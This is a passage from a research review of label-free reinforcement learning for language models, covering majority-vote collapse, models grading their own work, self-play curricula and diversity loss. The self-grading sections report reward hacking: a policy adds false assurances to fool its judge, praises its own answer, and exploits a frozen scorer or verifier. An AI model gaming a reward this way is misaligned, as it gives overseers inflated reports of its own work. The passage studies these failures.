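Ding next tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each input was six digits, and the network had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Brief training with labels raised the networks' accuracy to between 82% and 92%. Ding then trained them by majority vote without labels, in 924 runs with between 16 and 2,048 problems.

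The ordinary network often collapsed to one answer for every input. In one set of runs, none of six collapsed with 16 problems and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the network less certain, also caused more collapses.

To remove the shared direction, Ding built a second network that computes an output for each input, then subtracts the output for the same input with its two halves swapped. Any change that shifts every output equally cancels out. This network collapsed in none of 168 runs. The design guarantees part of that result, because swapping the halves always reverses the network's answer, which prevents it from giving the same answer to every possible input. In a more informative test, Ding added an adjustable constant to the output, which made a shared answer possible again. The network then collapsed in 132 of 168 runs with the weakest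 version of this constant and in 335 of 336 runs with the two stronger versions.

Predicting which runs would collapse was harder. Ding measured in the initial network how strongly a gradient step on one problem changed the answers to others, and put those values into the simulation. The simulation predicted a 46% chance of collapse on average, but 71% of the runs collapsed. The predicted and actual majority outcomes matched for 71% of the combinations of settings and dataset size, while predicting collapse every time would have been right for 73%. The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87% of the time.

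When the theory's predictions were wrong, they nearly always missed a collapse. One ordinary network started so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in a common shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory assumes that the links between problems stay fixed, but changes in those links do not explain the unexpected collapses in ordinary networks, where the links changed much less than in some others. In one of those others, the protective kind of sharing fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. A confident start therefore does not guarantee that a network will avoid collapse. Ding did not test any pre-trained language models.

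### Preventing the constant answer does not save accuracy

An obvious way to try to keep one answer from taking over is to reward variety across problems. Ding added a *marginal-entropy bonus*, which is largest when the average probability of plus over a batch is 50%. The bonus penalises a common shift but still lets the probability of plus on each problem approach 0 or 1. The theory implies that a bonus with weight above ½ should always stop a small common shift from growing.

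In the simulations, the bonus prevented collapse and kept accuracy at about 78%. In the ordinary Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with a bonus weight of 0.25, and none of 24 with a weight of 0.5 or more. But accuracy still fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The network had learned to answer plus to about half the inputs and minus to the rest, using a rule unrelated to the task.

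Ding attributes this to the many shared directions in a network. Some push one group of problems towards plus and another towards minus, which keeps the overall balance at 50%, so the bonus does not prevent this. When the bonus blocks the strongest direction, another can grow in its place. Measuring the most common answer's share across prompts would not reveal this kind of failure, since the answers remain varied. A 50% target would also be wrong for a task whose true answers are not evenly split.

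### Wrong votes that cancel

Wilson and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, start from the same fact that problems share parameters but reach a more reassuring result. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel when the algorithm adds up a batch. The sum of 100 vectors of equal length is about 10 times as long as one of them if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way. The contributions from correct votes partly share a direction, so their sum grows faster than the sum of the errors as the batch gets larger.

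To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient for each response and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, and changing the reward changes only the weights, so they could compare the updates that different rewards produce on the same responses.

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different prompts, so a perfect match is the wrong standard. Wilson and colleagues split the prompts into two halves and measured the cosine between updates from opposite halves (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.842 between two gold updates, 0.831 between two majority-vote updates, and 0.834 between one of each. They then corrected for the noise that comes from using a limited sample of prompts:

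estimated alignment = 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 1.00

The estimates for the five models, three Qwen and two Llama, ranged from about 1.00 to 1.01. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1. So before further training, the expected majority-vote update pointed in nearly the same direction as the gold update. The Llama estimates are less certain, and the lower end of one interval is 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees between the two updates.

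They next flipped some of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's gold rewards, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Both methods flipped about the same number of rewards. The table gives the estimated alignment with the uncorrupted gold update.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
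| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors weaken the update but preserve its direction. If each reward flips with probability ε, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, or 40% when ε is 30%. At that rate, the measurement was too noisy for Wilson and colleagues to give an interval. With the shared rule, a 30% error rate turned the update slightly away from the gold direction.

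Certainty rewards are more exposed to this problem than votes, because they favour the same kind of response on every prompt. For Intuitor's self-certainty reward, the alignment was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Controlling for response length raised both figures to about 0.96 or 0.97, so most of the shared error came from length.

The main analysis excludes prompts on which every response received the same gold reward, since these produce no gold update to compare with. This removed 92 of 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base. If all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, the vote is also unanimous, so excluding the prompt loses nothing. If all 16 are wrong, the vote can still reward one of the wrong answers, so the exclusion also removes the problems where a vote can only do harm.

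Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison with every prompt included. The part of the majority-vote update perpendicular to the gold update grew from 43% to 75% of the gold update's size, but the estimated alignment hardly changed, at 0.985. The extra errors were large but showed no clear common direction. However, the interval for the alignment runs from 0.940 to 1.073, and an alignment of 0.940 would allow a consistent perpendicular component about 36% as large as the component along the gold direction.

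### Do the two accounts conflict?

In both accounts, wrong votes are dangerous when they push in the same direction. Ding's model starts in the state that Wilson and colleagues measured, where the pushes from different problems cancel out. It predicts that a small imbalance will then grow.

Wilson and colleagues' measurements stop too early to test that prediction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps and last compared gradients at step 20, after about 82,000 rollouts. Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline only after 200,000 to 300,000 rollouts. At step 20, the estimated alignment was still 1.00, and the error had shrunk relative to the gold update. At step 10, the gradients were too inconsistent for a reliable estimate. A second run with a different seed showed the same dip in consistency, which Wilson and colleagues cannot explain. They also did not analyse a sharp rise in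 entropy after step 15.

The errors showed a faint sign of sharing a direction over time. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than if each step's error had pointed forwards or backwards at random. If the cosine stayed at 0.03, the shared part of the error would overtake the random part after about 33 steps. The shared part would still be small beside the gold signal, unless that signal faded as the model learned the problems it could solve.

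The accounts disagree about which training problems to use. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied prompts because they expect errors to accumulate when a model revisits the same ones. Ding's theory supports small sets, because revisiting a problem lets the model settle on an answer specific to that problem before a shared answer takes over. The experiments by He and colleagues fit Ding's theory better. With 32 problems and almost entirely wrong votes, their model saw each problem hundreds of times and became consistently wrong on those problems, but it did not collapse elsewhere. The SRT run on DAPO also declined before finishing its first pass, while the problems were still fresh.

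Measuring gradients throughout a collapse would help decide between the accounts. Researchers could train the same language model by majority vote in separate runs on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 problems, all for the same number of steps, with gold-trained runs for comparison. At regular checkpoints, they would compute the vote and gold updates on a fixed set of prompts, including some the model never solves. They would measure how closely the errors on different prompts align, and how strongly each update raises the probability of the same final answer on every prompt.

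If Ding is right, the push towards a common answer should grow before accuracy falls, and grow more with 512 problems than with 32. Removing this push from each update should prevent the constant answer, although another shared direction might replace it, as happened in the small Transformer. If the errors stay unrelated until after accuracy has fallen, the common answer is more likely a symptom of the collapse than its cause.

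## What happens when a model grades its own work or sets its own problems?

Researchers can ask a model to judge a response (True or False, or a mark out of nine) and use the verdict as the reward, instead of counting answers in a majority vote or adding up probabilities in a certainty reward. This works for essays and advice as well as for mathematics. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model might give useful verdicts on problems it usually fails to solve. But a verdict can depend on anything in the response, including its wording, so the policy has more ways to raise its reward than it does with a majority vote.

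### How wording and drift raise the score

Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, but 95% of wrong ones that end with an assurance such as "I have checked this twice". A group of eight contains two correct responses, four plain wrong ones and two wrong ones with the assurance. The average reward is about 0.61, which gives these expected advantages:

| Response | Rollouts | Chance of approval | Expected advantage |
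|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.90 | +0.29 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0.30 | −0.31 |
| Wrong, with assurance | 2 | 0.95 | +0.34 |

Training raises the probability of the confident wrong answers slightly more than that of the correct ones. If every response becomes confident, the judge will approve nearly all of them and the reward will hardly distinguish right from wrong.

If the judge is a frozen copy of the untrained model, its standard cannot drift, but the policy can still learn to exploit its weaknesses. In work by Zhao and colleagues, the policy had done this to a frozen certainty scorer by about the 100th update. Researchers can measure a frozen judge's error rate before training, but the figure applies only to the kind of responses they tested.

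If the judge shares its weights with the policy, every update to the policy also changes the judge. This does harm when the judge starts to rank responses differently, but not when it raises every score equally, since marks of 5, 5, 6 and 8 give the same advantages as 6, 6, 7 and 9. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and found that the judge's character affected the scores. Training that changes a model's character could therefore change its standards too. However, the judges favoured stories from their own character only slightly, so a judge whose standards change would not necessarily come to prefer its own style.

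A model can also misjudge an answer because it is already confident in it. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a model that is confident in a wrong answer rewards it too much and so reinforces it. The paper attributes this partly to rewards that depend too closely on the model's own predictions, and partly to an imbalance between over-rewarding wrong answers and under-rewarding correct ones. Freezing the judge does not remove the problem, because a frozen copy starts with the same errors as the policy.

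### A judge trained on its own verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge itself without human labels. The judge reads a question and two responses, writes a critique, and ends with −1 if the first response is better or +1 if the second is. For each pair, the algorithm averages eight sampled verdicts and adds the average of the labels it gave that pair earlier in training. The sign of the sum becomes the new label. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward of +1, and the others −1. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward.

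Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, an average of −0.25, but three of the four earlier labels favoured the second, an average of +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the second response wins despite losing the current vote. This memory stops one unlucky vote from reversing a label, but it also preserves early mistakes. If every earlier label was +1, eight verdicts of −1 only bring the sum to zero. (The printed formula divides *n* labels by *n* − 1, which would give the memory still more weight.) Liang and colleagues argue that early noise fades as labels accumulate. That would be true if later labels were independent of earlier ones, but the memory makes each label depend on those before it.

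A matching verdict earns a small typicality bonus of 0.1 if its critique is among the most similar to the rest of the group. The table shows average scores on five preference-judgement benchmarks after four passes through the training data.

| Training | Human labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on labels | Yes | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote | No | 69.5 | 71.7 |
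| ConsistRM | No | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM beat training on human labels with both models. On the smaller one, the critique bonus raised the JudgeBench score from 52.0 to 56.1 but lowered the RewardBench score from 81.4 to 80.3. JudgeBench is a useful check because it counts a verdict only if the judge is correct in both orders of the two responses. A judge that always preferred the first response would give perfectly consistent verdicts and could earn the full reward for them, but it would score zero on JudgeBench.

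Other biases could survive that check. If the untrained judge prefers the longer response 60% of the time regardless of quality, the longer response will usually win the vote, and training will turn a mild preference into a strong one. A policy trained against this judge could raise its score just by writing more. Benchmarks with fixed responses would test the judge less thoroughly than such a policy, because the policy would be rewarded for every new kind of response that the judge overrates.

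### Sixty runs without a marking scheme

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) let a model reward itself without any criteria. Qwen3.5-2B trained for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, each used once with 16 rollouts. Most of the prompts were about the model itself, its welfare or AI risk, and others were moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model gave it a reward from 0 to 9.

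Zhong ran 30 seeds with a follow-up that just asked for a grade, and 30 with one that told the model it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The reply containing the grade was rewarded only for naming a valid number, so nothing directly trained the model to give itself high marks. But the model already graded itself generously before training. Only 71 of its 248 replies to the plain grading question at that stage named a single number, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

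All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, while others expressed bliss, love of the universe or loyalty to the Party, and one wrote incoherent strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but trained models claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. In one run, the model learned to praise its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

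The self-praise is plainly an exploit, because the judge reads the praise along with the answer. The high marks for party loyalty are harder to explain. All the runs started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, so differences among runs with the same follow-up probably came from chance in the sampling. If one tone happened to score well early, training would make it more common, and the same updates could change how the model scored that tone later.

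Outputs can therefore narrow within a run while still varying across runs. Zhong found that the trained models were largely self-consistent across questions, which suggests that each had settled into its own persona. Text pooled from all 60 models would still look very diverse.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. Many trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question. This inflates the number that seem to claim feelings or consciousness, so Zhong filtered those models out of one comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a self-set standard can drift in arbitrary directions, but it cannot show how much accuracy a model would lose, because most of the prompts had no correct answer.

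### The Countdown test

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle whose answers are very easy to check. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 25 + 3 × 7 to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such problems. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted separately to judge whether the expression was valid and reached the target. Its verdict served as the reward.

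Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 validation problems than when they trained on average log-probability. Around step 200, the share of rewards that matched the gold reward fell, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. The share then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the gold reward rose throughout. A model trained with majority voting cannot recover this way once every vote is for the same wrong answer.

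The paper's description of the experiment leaves some doubt about whether the true answers entered the training. The ground-truth scoring function probably supplied rewards only for the gold-reward comparison run, and otherwise only measured accuracy. The paper mentions using this function "for reward score computation" and then lists all three training methods, including self-verification. But if it had supplied the rewards for the self-verification run, every reward would have matched the gold reward, and the dip at step 200 could not have happened. The paper also calls the model's verdict the proxy reward used during training, and the verification prompts in its appendix contain only the expression, the numbers and the target.

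A match rate above 0.5 is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. A judge that approved everything would have a match rate equal to the policy's accuracy, so the rate can rise just because the policy improves. The rise in the gold reward is stronger evidence, because the model would learn nothing from a judge that approved everything.

Countdown also gives the model little opportunity to persuade the judge, which sees the expression without the reasoning that led to it. The wording of the judge's instructions still mattered, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. That prompt instructs the judge to reject an expression immediately if it is missing or contains words, which may have prevented an easy exploit. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both prompts, improving from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

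He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward and argue that external checks stay equally reliable as the policy improves. That is true when a program evaluates the expression, but a model's verdict on the expression can become less reliable, as it did in the dip at step 200.

They also cite DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs, as support for accurate self-reward without labels, though they note that its implementation differs from theirs. It is weak support for training without labels because DeepSeek first trained the verifier on proofs scored by mathematical experts, and only then used it to reward the model that writes proofs. Later rounds replaced the experts with labels from many repeated automatic checks, but the verifier had already learned its grading standard from the human scores.

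### When the model also writes the problems

Self-play removes the need for human-written problems as well as answers. In R-Zero (2025), two copies of a base model take turns training. A *questioner* writes problems and a *solver* attempts each one several times. The questioner's reward is highest when about half the solver's attempts agree on an answer, and a penalty applies when a question repeats the wording of others in the batch. The solver then trains on the new questions, with the majority answer to each treated as correct.

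When half the attempts agree, the problem may be at the right level of difficulty, or it may be ambiguous or have no answer. The questioner earns the same reward in either case. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) found that invalid questions became more common over successive rounds of self-play. Filtering the questions by how consistently the solver answered them made invalid questions an even larger share of the training data, possibly because such a filter removes easy questions, most of which are valid.

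Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured whether the questions also become less varied. Mishra used a separate model to turn about 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset into vectors, grouped the vectors into 128 clusters that roughly correspond to mathematical topics, and assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster. (The paper calls the MATH problems the training split, but 12,500 is the size of the whole dataset, including the test problems. The clustering would have used only the wording of the questions.)

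Mishra ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for four rounds, each with six updates to the questioner and 20 to the solver. The table compares R-Zero's questions with those of the untrained model and of Prism, Mishra's modified method. The last column converts entropy into the number of equally common clusters that would give the same entropy.

| Questioner | Clusters used, of 128 | Share in the ten largest | Effective number of clusters |
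|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61% | 31 |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% | 13 |
| Prism | 107 | 42% | 56 |

The supply of problems narrowed sharply within 24 updates to the questioner. One cluster held 951 questions, which was almost two fifths of the total and nearly 50 times the average cluster size. Nearly all of them followed one template, which asks for the smallest *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another. The penalty for repeated wording did not prevent this because it applies only within a batch and does not detect the same problem in different words.

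One of Mishra's five printed examples is also invalid. It asks for the smallest *n* such that *x*ⁿ + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1. No such *n* exists, because *x*ⁿ would have to equal −1 at the roots of *x*² + *x* + 1. Those roots are cube roots of 1, so their powers are too, and −1 is not a cube root of 1. A majority vote would still choose one of the solver's answers and reward it.

### Rewarding new topics

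Prism makes two changes to R-Zero. It restarts the questioner from the latest solver in every round, in place of the previous questioner, and it pays a bonus for questions in neglected clusters. If *p* is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer, the questioner's reward is

(1 − |*p* − 0.75| / 0.4) × (1 + 5 × exp(−visits to the cluster / average visits))

for *p* between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero otherwise. The visit counts carry over from one round to the next, with older visits gradually losing weight. Some examples:

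| Share giving the most common answer | Visits to the cluster | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Almost none | 6.0 |
| 75% | Average | 2.8 |
| 75% | 50 times average | 1.0 |
| 50% | Almost none | 2.3 |
| 95% | Almost none | 0 |

The bonus can multiply a reward by up to six, but a question that the solver finds too easy or too hard earns no reward, however unusual it is. An ambiguous question in a neglected cluster can still earn a large reward because the formula checks only agreement.

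The evidence that Prism widens the range of questions is much stronger than the evidence that the wider range improves the solver. R-Zero raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 79.6% despite its narrow questions, and Prism reached 81.0%, about seven more correct answers. Restarting the questioner from the solver without the bonus gave 79.1%. Accuracy was lower than that with bonus weights of 1 and 8 (78.3% and 78.8%) and higher with weights of 3 and 5 (79.8% and 81.0%). If Mishra chose the weight of 5 from these results, then MATH-500 was used both to select the method and to test it. Prism's gains over R-Zero were larger on other tests, including about four points on AMC.

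Prism's coverage figures also come from the same clusters that its reward uses, so a questioner could raise the figures without writing problems that differ in any useful way. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests measuring variety with an independent model. The clusters also cannot represent topics missing from the MATH dataset.

R-Quest, a method from Li and colleagues, addresses invalid questions as well as repetition. It first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, then uses the solver's judgements to reward the questioner and filter the training data. A frozen copy of the base model compares pairs of questions to catch equivalent problems in different wording. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues report gains over ten rounds, with the best mathematical performance in the last. The solver's majority votes also stayed more reliable from round to round. However, the solver's judgements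 of validity are still self-referential, so they could drift like those of any other judge that keeps training.

### Getting the answers from a program

Absolute Zero (2025) uses a code executor instead of a vote. A single model proposes tasks about computer code and solves them, and the executor checks both steps. In one type of task, the model writes a program and an input, the executor runs the program to find the output, and the model then predicts that output. A program that crashes never becomes a training problem, and a wrong prediction gets no reward even if every rollout agrees on it. The method is limited to tasks that a computer can run.

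The executor checks whether an answer is right, but not whether the tasks are varied or worth learning from, so the proposer could still return to a few familiar kinds of program. Reliable answers also did not guarantee better results in mathematics. Mishra's comparison uses published scores for Absolute Zero, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 68.2% to 76.2% on MATH-500. This was a smaller gain than R-Zero's, though Absolute Zero had trained only on code. It scored higher than R-Zero on AIME 2025 (13.3% against 9.6%), but on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems, it scored 38.2%, below the base model's 42.3%.

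## How much diversity is lost, and does the missing label cause it?

Models also lose variety when they train on trusted answers, so the missing label cannot be the whole cause. Some of the loss is harmless, as when a model settles on the correct answer to a problem that has only one. The loss is harmful when the model stops using a second valid method, or stops finding a correct answer that it used to find occasionally. In creative writing, where many responses can be equally good, losing variety can itself be harmful.

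### Measuring variety

A single diversity score cannot tell these cases apart, because each measure looks at a different level of the output.

| Level | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt | Entropy of the final answers | Whether the remaining answer is right |
| Answers across prompts | Share of prompts that receive the most common answer | Wrong answers that vary between prompts |
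| Solution methods | Number of different methods among the correct responses | Problems the model no longer solves |
| Meaning of texts | Distance between responses, or number of clusters | Whether the responses are any good |
| Rare correct answers | Pass@k with a large *k* | Loss of a second method for the same problem |

In the earlier group of eight answers, which split four, two and two, the entropy is 1.5 bits, equivalent to about 2.8 equally common answers. It falls to zero when all eight answers are the same, whether right or wrong. To compare whole texts, researchers convert each one into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning, and measure the distances between vectors.

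Pass@k needs more than *k* samples to estimate well, since one batch of *k* attempts only shows whether that batch succeeded. The usual method draws *n* samples, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates the chance that a random subset of *k* contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With three correct answers in 256 samples, the estimated pass@64 is 58%.

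Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves six of them 50% of the time and the other four 3% of the time. Training raises the rate on the six to 90% and cuts the rate on the four to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 54% |
| 4 | 61% | 60% |
| 16 | 75% | 61% |
| 64 | 94% | 62% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 64. Which model is more useful depends on whether something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

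Pass@k would not reveal a lost method. If a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 30% of the time, and after training it solves the problem by algebra 90% of the time and never by geometry, pass@k still rises for every *k*.

### Gold rewards narrow models too

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models with the same models after training with gold rewards. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

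With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so guessing does not explain the result on these problems.

They also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped slightly, but the untrained model still scored higher at large *k*. A small KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point. Raising the trained model's temperature until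 its entropy matched the untrained model's recovered only a little of the loss, so reduced randomness explains only a small part of it.

### How can a correct reward lose correct answers?

With a gold reward, an ideal update on a single problem would never remove a rare correct answer. It would multiply that answer's odds by exp(1/β), however rare the answer is, by the same formula that applies to the majority answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) makes this point and attributes the loss to finite sampling. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout and so produce no update. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model and may remove the rare solution before training ever rewards it.

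This explanation predicts losses on problems that the untrained model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH competition problems with three seeds and found losses in that range. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems it had failed in all eight preliminary attempts improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large *k*. That supports the explanation, although the same intervention would also help if some other kind of drift caused the damage.

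In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) puts more weight on what problems share. In Liu's model, the policy chooses among a few strategies with the same probabilities on every problem. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and the policy uses A 60% of the time. Its pass@1 is 54%. Using A 90% of the time raises pass@1 to 66%, but success on B's problems falls from 40% to 10%. Liu proves that if every strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 must reduce success on at least one problem. If each problem had its own policy, ideal training would not reduce success on any of them.

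The theorem is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the model chooses each method with a fixed probability, whatever the problem. A language model can choose a method to suit the problem. If it learned to recognise the problems suited to B, it could use A more often on the others without solving fewer problems overall. The result therefore explains how a trade-off can arise, but it does not prove the paper's broader claim that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve.

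Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply to Yue and colleagues more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with gold rewards for 20 epochs on the MATH training set and averaged its results on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of the benefit came in the early epochs, and much of the later training reduced diversity with almost no gain in pass@1.

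A problem with only one correct rollout in eight may still have room to improve on pass@256, contrary to one argument that it has none. If its true success rate were 1/8, its pass@256 would already round to 1 at 14 decimal places. However, one success in eight does not show that the rate is 1/8. A problem with a 1% success rate produces at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 92%.

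Chen and colleagues also found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more went from solved to unsolved. A fall in average pass@k can therefore hide new successes. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of yielding no success in 256 attempts. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, which raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult tests.

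Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning in general can take a model beyond its starting abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply, argues that it can, given a suitable sequence of training problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends heavily on the starting model, and that training mostly sharpens what the model already does well but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

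### When several answers are equally good

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself. Maximising average reward gives a model no reason to keep two equally good answers when one will do. They go further and argue that training will actively favour the more common one. For outcomes *i* and *j* with probabilities *p* and advantages *a*, they derive

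rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

If both outcomes earn the same reward, their advantages are equal and the more probable one pulls ahead. With rewards of 0 and 1, though, the advantage of a correct outcome is 1 minus the success rate, so the pull weakens as the model improves. Suppose a model gives one valid answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Solving the equations for this case gives:

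| Success rate | Ratio of first valid answer to second |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 13 |

The ratio grows without limit, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. This is much slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe. Their claim that collapse happens with any algorithm is also too strong. Equally rewarded outcomes keep their original ratio under the idealised update that Liu analyses, and also under the policy that is optimal with a KL penalty.

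The experiments are more persuasive than the claim of inevitability. HypoSpace is a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, all known in advance. Sinha and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group. If five of eight rollouts give valid answer A, one gives valid answer B and two are invalid, each A rollout gets a reward of 1.6 and the B rollout gets 8. The group's mean reward is 2, so the update pushes A's probability down slightly and B's up strongly.

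| HypoSpace task | Valid answers found, GRPO | Valid answers found, modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it shows how much the modification helps and not how much GRPO lost.

A follow-up, *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to outcomes that never repeat exactly by dividing the reward by the number of similar outcomes. In a navigation task with four equally good destinations, GRPO sent every run to the same one, while the modified version sent 24% to 26% of attempts to each. The reward in this task was exactly right, so a missing label or faulty judge can't explain GRPO's collapse.

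These results concern problems with more than one valid answer. They do not explain why pass@k falls on problems with a single correct answer, because that answer has a positive advantage whenever the model samples it alongside a wrong one.

### What the missing label adds

A majority vote can make a correct answer less likely even when the model samples it, as in the earlier example of eight rollouts. The table compares a similar case with two others, using mean-centred advantages for groups of eight.

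| Group | Gold reward | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct, three scattered wrong answers | Correct answer +0.375 | Correct answer +0.375 |
| One correct, five sharing a wrong answer, two others | Correct answer +0.875 | Correct answer −0.625 |
| None correct, five sharing a wrong answer, three others | No update | Shared wrong answer +0.375 |

For a problem that the model solves 3% of the time, about 22% of groups contain a correct rollout. Training on those groups with a gold reward makes the correct answer more likely, whereas training on them with a vote usually makes it less likely.

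Wilson and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two runs that used the same prompts at every step and differed only in the reward. The table shows the results at step 10 on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, averaged over two seeds.

| Measure | Gold reward | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Maj@64 | 59.0% | 54.1% |
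| Pass@64 | 85.5% | 86.2% |

Using votes had not lowered pass@64 by this point, and the gold run's advantage on the other measures was smaller than the spread between seeds. The difference was clearer at step 20 on all 500 problems. Single-sample accuracy had risen by 26.2 points with gold rewards and 23.7 points with votes, but Maj@64 had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold rewards and only to 77.2% with votes. Both rewards made the model's answers more consistent, but the gold reward did much more to correct its most common answers.

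Twenty steps are too few to show the long-run effect of each reward on rare answers. In the much longer DAPO runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the model trained on gold labels kept improving, while the one trained on votes collapsed to a single answer. So although gold training can narrow a model, the vote caused the collapse onto wrong answers in those runs.

### Typical writing

The argument for rewarding agreement does not apply to story prompts, because they have no single correct answer. Good stories can differ from each other, but a reward for closeness to the centre of the group, such as Latent-GRPO's, penalises the most distinctive story however good it is.

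Human judgements can also favour typical writing. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) describes a *typicality bias* in the preference data used to train language models. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer responses that an untrained model finds more likely, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias.

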